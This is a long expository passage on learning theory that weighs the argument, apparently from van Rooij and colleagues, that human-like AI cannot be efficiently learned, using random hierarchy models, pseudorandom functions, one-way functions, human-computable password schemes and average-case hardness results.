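| P | ab, bc or ca |
| Q | aa, ba or cb |
| R | ac, bb or cc |

The string "abaa" belongs to the class "yes" because "ab" comes from P and "aa" from Q. Replacing "ab" with its synonym "bc" doesn't change the class.

A learner that sees only strings and their classes can find the synonyms by counting. Strings that begin with "ab", "bc" or "ca" are always "yes", strings that begin with "aa", "ba" or "cb" are always "no", and strings that begin with "ac", "bb" or "cc" are "yes" half the time. The learner can sort the nine pairs into these three groups, replace each pair with a letter for its group, and continue with a string half as long.

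With more levels, these differences in frequency become fainter. Suppose each level has $v$ possible features and there are $n_c$ classes. From a given class, $m^L$ sequences of choices lead to the $mv$ possible groups at a given position, so each group's frequency depends on about $m^L/(mv)$ random choices. Its relative deviation from the average is about one over the square root of that number. A sample of $P$ strings contains about $P/(n_cmv)$ examples of each combination of group and class, which gives a relative sampling error of one over *its* square root. The differences become visible when the two are equal:

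$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}}=\sqrt{\frac{n_cmv}{P}}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P^*\approx n_c\,m^L.$$

An input has length $d=s^L$, so $P^*$ equals $n_c\,d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, which is polynomial in $d$, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. If $s=2$ and $m$, $v$ and $n_c$ are all 8, there are about 17 million possible inputs of length 8, and the formula gives 4,096 samples. At length 32, there are about $8\times10^{28}$ possible inputs, but the formula gives only 262,144 samples.

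Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by generating many such tasks and training networks on different numbers of examples. They measured how many examples convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers needed to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing, and the results closely followed $n_cm^L$. Networks with one hidden layer needed a large fraction of all possible inputs. At the sample size where the deep networks learned the task, their internal activity also stopped changing when the researchers swapped synonyms.

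They then chose rules that made every group equally common in every class, at every level. The tasks kept the same layered structure, and the networks' design still matched it. But the networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two features and two synonyms, this version of the task is parity. Layered structure therefore doesn't help these networks unless small parts of the input carry some information about the class.

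With some settings, the random hierarchy model produces every possible string, so learning doesn't require low-dimensional data. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the target doesn't have to vary smoothly either.

The formula $n_cm^L$ is based on experiments and an approximate calculation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) later proved that gradient methods can efficiently train a deep convolutional network to learn these tasks under mild conditions.

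### From artificial grammars to text

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) rather than a class. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) adapts the random hierarchy model to this task by having the learner predict the last symbol of a string from the others. The learner improves in stages, as more data lets it detect weaker correlations and infer more of the hierarchy above the last symbol.

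Some words are far more common than others, as Zipf's law describes. According to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), when the rules that generate strings have unequal frequencies, this changes how fast a network learns to classify the strings, but the long-run rate of improvement in next-token prediction depends only on the hierarchy.

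What a network is trained to predict also affects how many samples it needs. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) analyses networks that learn to predict their own internal representations of the input instead of the raw symbols. On the random hierarchy model, these networks need on the order of $m^3$ samples, and this order doesn't depend on the number of levels.

In the original model, every string has the same tree of parts, unlike real sentences. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) mentions a recent extension to trees of different shapes. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) uses a related family of random grammars to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It reports that transformers learn dense grammars one level at a time. In the simplest case, with one level, training time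 grows in proportion to vocabulary size for dense grammars but only as its square root for sparse ones. A vocabulary 100 times larger therefore takes 100 times as long to train on if the grammar is dense, but 10 times as long if it is sparse.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link to measured data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how fast the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. They predict how quickly a language model's error falls as its training data grow from these two measurements alone. The predictions closely matched results from GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

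The argument about signal and sampling error suggests why two measurements could be enough. With more data, the model can detect fainter correlations and so use tokens from further back. The second measurement is of how much those tokens improve its predictions. This theory describes how fast certain networks improve on two collections of text. It doesn't prove that an efficient learner can learn everything predictable in them.

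### How far these models are from human behaviour

The positive theorems have the logical form that critics of the Ingenia theorem need, since they show that a single learner succeeds on a family of possible targets. But theorists choose each family because it resembles natural data in some respect and allows a proof. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) acknowledges that its bounds apply to a simplified model of text that is not intended for generating text, and that most tokens in real text have a negligible chance of coming next.

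*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) aims for a class of targets rich enough to capture reality, and proves that residual networks trained one layer at a time can learn hierarchical targets. One of its examples, the "Brain Dump" hierarchy, has many detailed labels, each defined by its own collection of neurons. The proof assumes that these collections are chosen at random before learning starts. The random hierarchy model also relies on randomness, because random rules almost always leave differences in frequency that a learner can find. Human conventions are not random in this sense, and no adversary chose them to hide every clue, so it is not obvious that either the typical case or the worst case of these models describes them.

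No published theorem appears to start from measurements of how people behave and conclude that their behaviour is efficiently learnable. Such a theorem would require measuring something like the leap in people's responses, and early success in prediction is a poor guide to it. For example, the target $x_1+x_2x_3\cdots x_{100}$ has a leap of 99. A network could quickly learn the first term, which accounts for half of the variation in the output, but it would then make no visible progress, and its learning curve would look the same if the other half were random.

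## Must behaviour produced by an efficient brain be efficiently learnable?

If the brain's efficiency guaranteed that its output is learnable, nobody would need to measure the structure of behaviour. The argument for this guarantee starts from the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts and answers most questions within seconds. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a reply that takes one second can't depend on more than a few hundred steps in a row. The rule that links situations to replies must therefore have an efficient program of limited size. According to the argument, the existence of such a program means that a machine can find it from examples.

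The argument is right about the amount of data. The number of samples a learner needs grows only in proportion to the length of the program, although that number can still be large. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, and if a full description took $10^{15}$ bits, then by the standard formula a learner would need about $7\times10^{16}$ samples to get the error down to 1%. But the argument does not bound the computing time needed to find the program.

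### Quick to compute, infeasible to predict

Pseudorandom functions are the standard counterexample. In the mid-1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build them from a pseudorandom generator, an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. Suppose the generator doubles the length of its seed. To evaluate the function on the input 101:

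1. Run the generator on the secret seed and keep the right half of the output, because the first input bit is 1.
2. Run the generator on that half and keep the left half, because the second bit is 0.
3. Run it once more and keep the right half, because the third bit is 1. The first bit of the result is the answer.

Computing the answer for a 100-bit input takes only 100 runs of the generator, although there are about $10^{30}$ such inputs. Anyone who could efficiently predict the answers on new inputs could also tell the generator's output from coin flips.

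A generator of this kind exists if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm can work back from a typical output to an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and P ≠ NP might be true even if they don't.

The brain's limited number of steps doesn't guarantee that its behaviour is efficiently learnable. In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that are pseudorandom under a standard assumption from number theory and that circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute. Each gate in these circuits adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes such circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

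They also prove that if an efficient learner exists for all small circuits, even one that only slightly beats guessing on average, then one-way functions can't exist. Machine learning's practical success doesn't conflict with this, because nobody has shown that the systems in use can learn arbitrary small circuits or break standard cryptography.

### If one-way functions do not exist

If one-way functions did not exist, the argument that an efficient brain must produce efficiently learnable behaviour would be nearly right. In 1993 Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton proved this for rules that a known, efficient procedure draws at random. Suppose the procedure uses 1,000 random bits to choose a rule, and we apply the rule to 2,000 random inputs of 100 bits each. This process turns 201,000 random bits into 202,000 bits, which are the inputs followed by their labels.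 Because it produces more bits than it uses, it is a candidate pseudorandom generator. If no such generator is secure, some efficient test can tell the true labels from coin flips.

That test can be turned into a predictor. Suppose it accepts lists with true labels 10 percentage points more often than lists with random ones. If we replace the true labels with coin flips one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 10 points over 2,000 replacements, or 0.005 points per label on average. To predict the label of a new input:

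1. Put the input at a random position in the list of samples.
2. Keep the true labels before that position, and use coin flips for that position and everything after it.
3. If the test accepts, predict the coin flip at that position. Otherwise, predict the opposite.

This is right 50.005% of the time. Blum and colleagues also obtained accurate predictions, using a different method that inverts a function directly. The function takes the source's hidden random bits as input and outputs everything the learner has seen. A learner that can invert this function can find hidden bits that would have produced the same history, then run the source forward from there to predict what comes next.

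The learner has to choose at random among the hidden bits that fit the data. If two thirds of the equally likely possibilities lead to "yes" and one third to "no", a random choice gives "yes" with the correct probability of two thirds, but an arbitrary choice might always give "no". Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if no one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can also make this random choice, at least approximately.

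Naor and Rothblum (2006), in *Learning to Impersonate*, applied the idea to a source that changes over time. Alice and Bob share a secret, and Eve watches them interact, then tries to impersonate Bob, whose behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. The number of observations Eve needs is proportional to the number of secret bits. However, she can always do the necessary computation efficiently if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

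This Eve knows how Bob works except for the secret, and nobody knows that much about a brain. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin sketched, without formal statements, a way to extrapolate from a source without knowing how it works, essentially by drawing both the source's program and its hidden bits at random. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) developed this approach into a learner that needs no prior knowledge of the distributions involved, again assuming that one-way functions do not exist.

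The time this extrapolation takes depends on the history's computational depth, which is roughly how much longer its description becomes if the program that prints it has to be fast. Each extra bit of depth can double the extrapolation's running time. Coin flips have almost no depth, since neither a fast program nor a slow one can describe them briefly, so the method is fast for typical random secrets. But it can be slow for some other sources. A brain could be one of them, because a program that simulated billions of years of evolution might be much shorter than a list of the brain's connections, though this is speculation.

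A later result covers every unknown efficient source, and so removes the reliance on typical secrets. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima assume that an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any given string. This implies that one-way functions don't exist, even in a weaker form that allows them to depend on a public string. If $s$ is the length of the source's program and the learner predicts $n$ bits at a time, Goldberg and colleagues give the number of observations as about

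$$n^2\,s\,\varepsilon^{-6}\,\delta^{-5},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the predicted probabilities and $\delta$ is the share of positions at which the learner may miss that target. For a source with a program of 1,000 bits, one bit at a time and both tolerances at 10%, that is $10^{14}$ observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner with unlimited computing time would need about a million.

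Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so these learners probably don't. But the results show that the Ingenia theorem and the tempting argument are not exact opposites. The theorem assumes only that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, which could be true even if one-way functions don't exist. Impagliazzo used the name Pessiland for a world where NP problems are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. The theorem would hold in Pessiland, yet an efficient learner could predict almost every source that starts from a random secret.

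The theorem's limit on program length helps explain how both could be true. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that predicts well. A learner can predict well without knowing that length.

### Secrets that people can compute with

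People can also compute functions that are hard to learn, even without pen and paper. In 2001 Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum proposed that people log in by working out the parity of a secret subset of the bits on a screen and deliberately giving a wrong answer now and then. To learn the secret, an eavesdropper has to solve noisy parity.

Jeremiah Blocki, Blum, Anupam Datta and Santosh Vempala later designed schemes in which the user never has to lie. The user memorizes a random digit for each of, say, 100 pictures. In one version, the screen shows 14 of the pictures, and the user works out one digit of a password as follows:

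1. Recall the digit for the eleventh picture. If it is 3, go to the picture in position 3 among the first ten, counting from zero.
2. Recall the digit for that picture, and add the digits for the last three pictures.
3. Type the last digit of the total. If the four digits are 4, 9, 5 and 2, the total is 20, so the answer is 0.

Blocki and colleagues count nine simple operations. They prove that an attacker who uses only averages over the data needs on the order of $n^2$ observed responses to recover the secret, where $n$ is the number of pictures. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10,000 responses for 100 pictures, or a thousand ten-digit passwords. The secret is 100 digits long, so an attacker with unlimited computing time could probably work it out from a few hundred responses.

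This refutes the claim that whatever a brain computes quickly must be easy to learn from examples. But it is a weaker counterexample than a pseudorandom function. The required number of responses grows only as the square of the number of pictures, so learning is difficult but not infeasible in the sense of complexity theory. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who combine individual responses in arbitrary ways.

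The difficulty also depends on what the learner has to achieve. Eve has to answer as Bob would, because Alice knows the secret and will notice a wrong digit. A machine that only has to be human-like could memorize 100 random digits of its own and follow the same three steps. Its responses would differ from Bob's, but so would any other person's. Individual secrets therefore make it hard to impersonate a particular person, which is a different task from behaving like a human.

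Records of behaviour can also be hard to predict because they list things in a different order from how people produced them. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a text that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer chose the primes and then multiplied them, which is easy, but a program that predicts the text from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes.

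Full knowledge of the writer wouldn't help a system work out the primes from their product. Goldberg and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can always predict labels well, even when given the complete program that generates the labelled examples. But a person who saw only the product couldn't name the primes either, so a system that fails to factor it predicts the text poorly without being any less human-like.

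### Do simple physical laws make a difference?

Pseudorandom functions and password schemes are deliberate designs, and ordinary behaviour may be different. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that neural networks work well because the laws of physics are simple. Physicists describe a system by its energy, which is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4 in which each variable interacts only with a few neighbours. If $H_y(x)$ plays the role of the energy of an image $x$ produced by a cause $y$, such as a cat, then Bayes' theorem gives

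$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{-H_y(x)}}{\sum_{z}p(z)\,e^{-H_{z}(x)}}.$$

A network can therefore recognize the cause if it can compute $H_y$. For an image with a million pixels, a general polynomial of degree 2 has about $5\times10^{11}$ coefficients. If each pixel interacts only with the four pixels next to it, the polynomial needs only about 4 million. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons can multiply two numbers as accurately as desired, so a fairly small network can compute such a polynomial. They add that natural data often arise through a series of simple steps, which a deep network can undo one at a time.

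This may explain why small networks can represent many useful rules, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A laptop that encrypts a file obeys the same simple laws as everything else, and each step of the encryption is simple too. Undoing a series of simple steps can still be infeasible, and one-way functions rely on this. Local interactions don't guarantee easy problems either. In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest energy of certain three-dimensional grids of magnets is NP-hard, even though only neighbours interact.

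Tomaso Poggio and colleagues start from efficient computation instead of physics. Any efficient program can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size whose gates have two inputs each. They conclude that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning it is composed of functions that each depend on only a few variables. To approximate a general smooth function of eight variables to within 0.1, a network may need on the order of $10^8$ units. If the function is a tree of seven functions of two variables, a deep network needs only about 700. Both estimates are for the lowest degree of smoothness and leave out constants.

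But this property is too general to settle whether behaviour is learnable. Pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable, so they too are compositions of small parts. A learner that sees only inputs and outputs must infer how the parts fit together, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can always do this. Poggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that important questions about learnability remain open.

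Hard functions may not need careful design, so they might arise in a brain even if evolution, unlike cryptographers, had no reason to make functions unpredictable. Goldreich suggested in 2000 that a randomly wired circuit is one-way even when each output bit depends on only a few input bits, and the proposal has held up fairly well for suitable choices of the gates.

A better reason to expect ordinary behaviour to be learnable is that people learn much of it from one another. In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught a volunteer an artificial language, tested them, and taught their answers, including the mistakes, to the next volunteer. Over ten rounds the language became easier to learn and more regular. A convention that is too hard to learn from examples is unlikely to survive for many generations. This argument applies to shared behaviour such as language and manners,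 and less to behaviour peculiar to one person. It also shows only that a human brain can learn these things, given its innate biases and the chance to ask questions.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper makes a different argument, based on physics. If the Earth is a physical system that produced beings with human language, and producing such beings is intractable provided that P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He concludes that sceptics who simply assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question. This is a fair challenge to the view that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. It has less force against van Rooij's group, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, whereas evolution worked without such samples and over billions of years.

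### When the working is part of the data

People can also carry out algorithms step by step, so a defender of the Ingenia theorem might say that human data include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, some of which are infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy discusses this as a possible repair of the proof. He first replies that human working memory is small, so people who carry out long algorithms usually write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier.

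Parity shows how much easier learning becomes when examples include the intermediate steps. Suppose the target is the parity of 50 secret bits out of 100. There are about $10^{29}$ subsets of that size, and learners that rely on averages can't narrow them down. Now suppose each example also gives the parity of the first two secret bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all 50. Each of these 49 values is the parity of two earlier values, which may be input bits or previous results. A learner can find the right pair at each step by trying all the possibilities. There are 4,950 pairs to try at the first step and 10,878 at the last, and fewer than 400,000 in total.

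Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a recurrent neural network, which processes its input one piece at a time, can learn parity by gradient training if its training data include such steps. Their theorem extends to any task that breaks down into a polynomial number of simple subtasks, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. Several later results develop the idea:

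- Eran Malach showed in 2023 that even very simple next-token predictors can learn any efficiently computable function if the training data contain suitable intermediate steps.
- Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate results, whereas gradient methods with limited precision need many updates without them.
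- Nirmit Joshi and colleagues studied learners in 2025 that apply the same rule at every step. The number of examples they need doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, because each example shows the rule at work many times.

The same approach works for a pseudorandom function with a fixed seed if every example shows the value at every gate in its circuit. The circuit has polynomially many gates, and a learner can then work out each one separately. The function is hard to learn only because those values are hidden. In the late 1990s, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring the cards' power use during encryption, which leaked information about intermediate values.

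Guerzhoy objects that the learning problem may become unnatural if the data leave out the working. His example is the one-time pad, a random string as long as the message that the sender adds to it bit by bit and never uses again. With the message 1011 and the pad 0110, the result is 1101. If the pad is secret, nobody can learn to predict the results, since every string of the right length is equally likely. But the example is extreme, as Guerzhoy says, and it differs from the cases in the Ingenia theorem, where a good program is guaranteed to exist. No short program predicts the results of a fresh pad every time. Someone who encrypts many messages by hand with the same short key is a closer match.

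His second reply is that people may carry out only known algorithms, or ones close to them. He thinks the learning problem would very likely be tractable if the training data included Python code for all of these. That seems plausible for long division or sorting a list, but it is less convincing for procedures that use a secret. A few lines of Python can describe all of the password scheme except the 100 digits that only the user knows.

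Anyone can make a data set unlearnable by selecting the right examples, such as encrypted messages without their keys. Guerzhoy therefore asks defenders to show that any unlearnable subset of human behaviour is "interesting", meaning that people would want a machine to learn it for its own sake. Responses to a password challenge seem to fail this test, because a machine does not need to reproduce another person's secret to behave like a person.

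Defenders have a stronger case with skills that people use without writing anything down, such as judging from someone's face whether a joke went too far. The intermediate steps in these skills are neural activity, which almost no data set records, so the theorems about visible working don't apply. But many people have these skills and learned them partly from experience, without access to anyone else's neural activity.

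## Could a hardness proof be stated for human data alone?

A defender of the Ingenia theorem might hope to find behaviour that machines can't feasibly learn in skills such as judging from a face whether a joke went too far. Proving this would require a theorem about human data, whereas the existing one is about learners that must succeed on every samplable distribution. Guerzhoy thinks researchers could try to reduce a known hard problem to learning from human data, though he doesn't claim that anyone would succeed.

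### Defining the human distribution

A reduction has to end in a mathematically defined problem. Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij's group describes the human distribution only in words, as the situations and behaviours one would observe in people. Nobody can prove a theorem about that distribution without a rigorous definition. He adds that researchers could perhaps check such a reduction empirically, but a reduction covers infinitely many instances and an experiment can check only a few.

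Defining $D_{\text{human}}$ would be difficult even with unlimited recordings. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that real engineers don't know exactly which situation led to which behaviour, or how to divide behaviour into units. As a concession, they assume Dr. Ingenia doesn't face these problems, but anyone defining $D_{\text{human}}$ would have to solve them. If someone pauses, laughs and then says "fine", they would have to decide whether that is one behaviour or three, and whether the situation includes last night's quarrel. The formal problem also requires a set of acceptable behaviours for every string of $n$ bits, including strings that don't describe any human situation.

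A theorem could avoid describing people exactly if it covered a class of distributions that surely includes the human one, such as everything that a bounded cognitive model can produce. The model could be, for example, any program of at most $10^{15}$ bits that answers within a few hundred consecutive steps. (For an asymptotic theorem, these limits would have to grow with $n$.) This class is still far too broad, because a program that stores a few keys and adds up parities fits easily within the limits. The class therefore includes Hirahara's encrypted committees and pseudorandom functions that shallow circuits can compute, so a hardness theorem for it would have the same fault as the original.

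Facts about how people acquire behaviour could narrow the class. Suppose it contains only behaviour that a child with human innate biases could learn from other people. That excludes the encrypted committees, but it also means that the child is an efficient learner for every distribution in the class. A theorem could still show that learning from random samples is less effective than learning by asking questions, as a child can. Or it could treat the innate biases as unknown, since engineers don't know them, and require one learner to handle all the biases that people might have. This version seems the most promising, but nobody has described that range of biases, and describing it would require cognitive science more than complexity theory.

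### Hardness on average

Average-case hardness seems better suited to human data because it concerns typical cases. In the standard framework, which Leonid Levin set up in 1986, each problem pairs a computational question with a distribution over its instances. SAT with random clauses and SAT with chip-verification formulas are different problems, so one can be hard while the other is easy.

Levin had to define "fast on average" with some care. Suppose an algorithm takes $n$ steps on almost all inputs, but $2^n$ steps on one input in $2^n$. For $n=100$, the average is about 101 steps. On a machine that needs the square of each number of steps, the rare input takes $2^{200}$ steps and the average jumps to about $2^{100}$. Levin's definition avoids this dependence on the machine by requiring only that some fixed power of the running time $T$ have a small average:

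$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D_n}\left[T(x)^{\varepsilon}\right]\le C\,n\qquad\text{for some constants }\varepsilon>0\text{ and }C.$$

With $\varepsilon=1/2$, the algorithm passes on both machines.

A reduction between two such pairs must also account for how common the instances are. If it turned typical instances of a hard problem into very rare instances of another, an algorithm could do well on the second problem and still be useless for the first. Levin therefore allowed a reduction to make instances rarer by at most a polynomial factor.

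In a learning problem, each instance is a data source, so a claim that human behaviour is hard to learn on average needs a distribution over possible sources. This distribution represents what engineers don't know about people before they collect data. If only one source were possible, a stored program that predicts it would be enough.

### From random constraints to learning

In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013), Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed how to derive hardness of learning from average-case assumptions. They built on Uriel Feige's 2002 assumption that no efficient algorithm can identify most random 3-SAT formulas with many more clauses than variables as unsatisfiable without sometimes labeling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable too.

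The method is easiest to follow with a version that uses parities. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, and each constraint lists 20 of them and specifies whether an odd or an even number are true. Either some assignment agrees with at least 90% of the constraints, or coin flips decided every "odd" and "even". An efficient learner that tolerates 10% wrong labels could tell which:

1. Turn each constraint into an example, with the list of 20 variables as the input and "odd" or "even" as the label.
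2. Run the learner on half of the examples.
3. Test the program it returns on the other half.
4. If the program clearly beats chance, answer that a good assignment exists. Otherwise, answer "coin flips".

If a good assignment exists, a good rule exists too, which looks up the 20 values and counts. If the labels are coin flips, the program can't predict labels the learner hasn't seen, whatever its length or form. So if telling the two cases apart is infeasible, this kind of learning is infeasible too, and the proof needs no limit on program size. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015), by Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer, lists three hardness results from this approach, for learning DNF formulas, learning regions where four halfspaces all output "yes", and getting within any constant factor of the best halfspace's error when some labels are wrong.

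These results depend on assumptions that are less secure than P ≠ NP. The best algorithms known in 2013 could refute random 3-SAT formulas with $n$ variables and about $n^{1.5}$ clauses, or about 32,000 clauses for 1,000 variables. A learner may use any polynomial number of samples, so Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz needed problems that stay hard with any polynomial number of constraints. They proposed that many unusual kinds of constraint have this property, and called this the strong random constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) assumption. Their evidence was that the shortest resolution proofs that such problems have no solution are exponentially long unless there are very many constraints, but this doesn't cover algorithms that work differently from resolution.

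*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, reports that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer then found an efficient algorithm for one of the cases that was hard under the assumption. In 2016 Daniely based the halfspace result on an assumption about parities instead. For parities of $k$ out of $n$ variables, the known efficient methods need about $n^{k/2}$ constraints, which is $10^{30}$ for $k=20$ and $n=1{,}000$. Under his assumption, no efficient learner can be guaranteed to do noticeably better than a coin flip, even if some halfspace is right 99% of the time.

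The assumptions concern typical unsolvable formulas, but the algorithm must recognize *every* solvable or nearly solvable one, however unusual. The source on which a given learner fails may therefore be unusual too. Showing that typical sources are hard also requires assuming that solvable formulas from some stated random procedure look like unsolvable ones. Cryptographers make such assumptions, so a defender could add one.

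### What human data would have to contain

To see what it would take to find such constraints in human behaviour, imagine a host who knows 1,000 people and privately likes some of them. Shown a list of 20 possible guests, the host accepts it if the number of liked people on it is odd. Apart from the host's occasional mistakes, a learner that sees only lists and answers then faces the parity problem above. A hardness proof would have to establish several further facts:

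- Such situations are common enough to matter. If they make up 1% of all situations, a learner that guesses the answers to them loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, which can't prevent it from beating chance overall.
- No other behaviour reveals the hidden attitudes. If the host greets liked people more warmly, one greeting for each acquaintance gives everything away.
- The reduction can supply the rest of the data. A learner for human behaviour expects conversations and chess games as well as guest lists, and the reduction must produce them without knowing whom the host likes.

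If cognition is computation, an efficient program for the rest of human behaviour exists, and the reduction could use it to meet the last condition. A proof that nobody can feasibly find a human-like program would then contain most of such a program. A learner could store the same part, so the proof would show only that the guest lists are hard to learn.

Real hosts probably don't count this way either. They are more likely to accept a list if they like more of the people on it. Each guest then has a small effect on the average answer, so a learner can find the hidden attitudes one at a time.

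### Starting from NP-hardness alone

A defender might prefer to derive the hardness of learning from P ≠ NP instead of from these special assumptions. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that, when the learner may return any efficient program, several common types of reduction can't provide such a proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is an infinite series of complexity classes built on NP, and most theorists believe that it doesn't collapse, meaning that its levels are all different.

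In the simplest case, the reduction turns a formula into one data source. If the formula is satisfiable, a small program predicts the labels perfectly, and if not, no program of any length predicts them well. Given the input, the label therefore has no uncertainty in the first case and up to one bit in the second, so estimating this uncertainty would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The estimation problem is in a class called statistical zero knowledge, and if that class contained an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

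Hirahara's proof avoids the obstacle by limiting program size, the same limit that makes his instances so unlike an engineer's task. In his construction, the input determines the label whether or not a small group covers all the committees, so the uncertainty is zero in both cases. The two cases differ only in the length of the shortest good program.

A proof without the limit would probably need to use the learner in several rounds, choosing later learning problems based on earlier results. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that if a fixed number of rounds were enough, any problem in NP that is hard on average would yield a one-way function. That would rule out Pessiland, so such a proof would be a major discovery. But it still wouldn't show whether learning from human data is hard, because the reduction would still build its data sources from formulas.

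### Growing inputs and finite lives

Hardness proofs describe what happens as the input size $n$ grows without limit, but Van Rooij and colleagues apply theirs to inputs of realistic size. They accept that AI-by-Learning may be feasible for trivially simple situations, where $n$ is small, but argue that situations of human complexity, where $n$ is medium to large, would take an astronomical amount of time and an astronomical number of samples.

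The claim about samples seems wrong even for the theorem's own hard cases. By the standard counting argument, a learner with enough computing time needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the program limit $K$. But the learner may run out of computing time.

For computing time, the illustration assumes that learning is already hard at human sizes. The theorem implies only that every efficient learner fails at infinitely many sizes, and the first of these could be far larger than any human situation. The reduction may also require situations longer than human ones. A 15-minute conversation at 150 words a minute contains about 13,500 characters, or 108,000 bits at eight bits per character. If, for example, the reduction turns a formula with $N$ variables into situations of $N^5$ bits, the conversation is long enough for a formula with only 10 variables, which has 1,024 possible assignments.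 A formula with 300 variables would need situations of 2.4 trillion bits.

When engineers cut an intractable procedure short, the resulting system won't necessarily fail on a particular data source, although Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that it must fail at the learning problem. Solvers in the SAT competition stop at a time limit too, and the 2025 winner still solved most of the formulas.

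Human situations also have a maximum length, because people live for only about 2.5 billion seconds. Beyond that length, $D_{\text{human}}$ describes an idealized person with unlimited time and memory. Many infinite sequences of distributions agree with everything real people do and differ only at greater lengths. Some are easy to learn and others are hard, so the growth rate depends partly on how we idealize people.

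A defender could fairly reply that computer scientists describe sorting algorithms asymptotically too, although every real list is finite. But computer scientists can also count the steps needed to sort a list of a million items. Cryptographers also make claims about fixed sizes, such as that the best published attack that recovers a 128-bit key of the AES cipher takes about $2^{126}$ steps. Someone repairing the proof could aim for a similar claim, such as that no learner can beat chance on situations of 100,000 bits in fewer than $10^{30}$ steps. The proof would need an assumption about a problem of fixed size, an exact count of what the reduction adds, and a range of possible rules, so that a learner couldn't succeed by using stored answers.

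### What the critics have not proved

The critics have no theorem about human behaviour either. To prove that human behaviour is efficiently learnable, they would need either the same missing definition or a class of candidate distributions. They would also need a learner that stays efficient as situations get longer.

Successful systems can't settle the asymptotic question by themselves. Suppose training time grows as $n^{\log\log n}$, which is faster than any polynomial. With logarithms to base 2, the exponent rises only from 3.3 when $n$ is 1,000 to 4.3 when $n$ is a million, so someone who measured training time over that range could easily mistake its growth for polynomial.

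Most evidence of success comes from held-out tests, which check a program on recorded examples that its developers kept out of training. If a fifth of human situations are never recorded, a program could pass every test and still fail in that fifth. A larger test drawn from the same collection wouldn't help, because it would omit the same situations.

Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore right to ask for more rigorous tests. But they add that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every passed test counts as too lenient, no result could count against their view. It would be fairer for both sides to agree on the situations and the pass mark before anyone runs the test.
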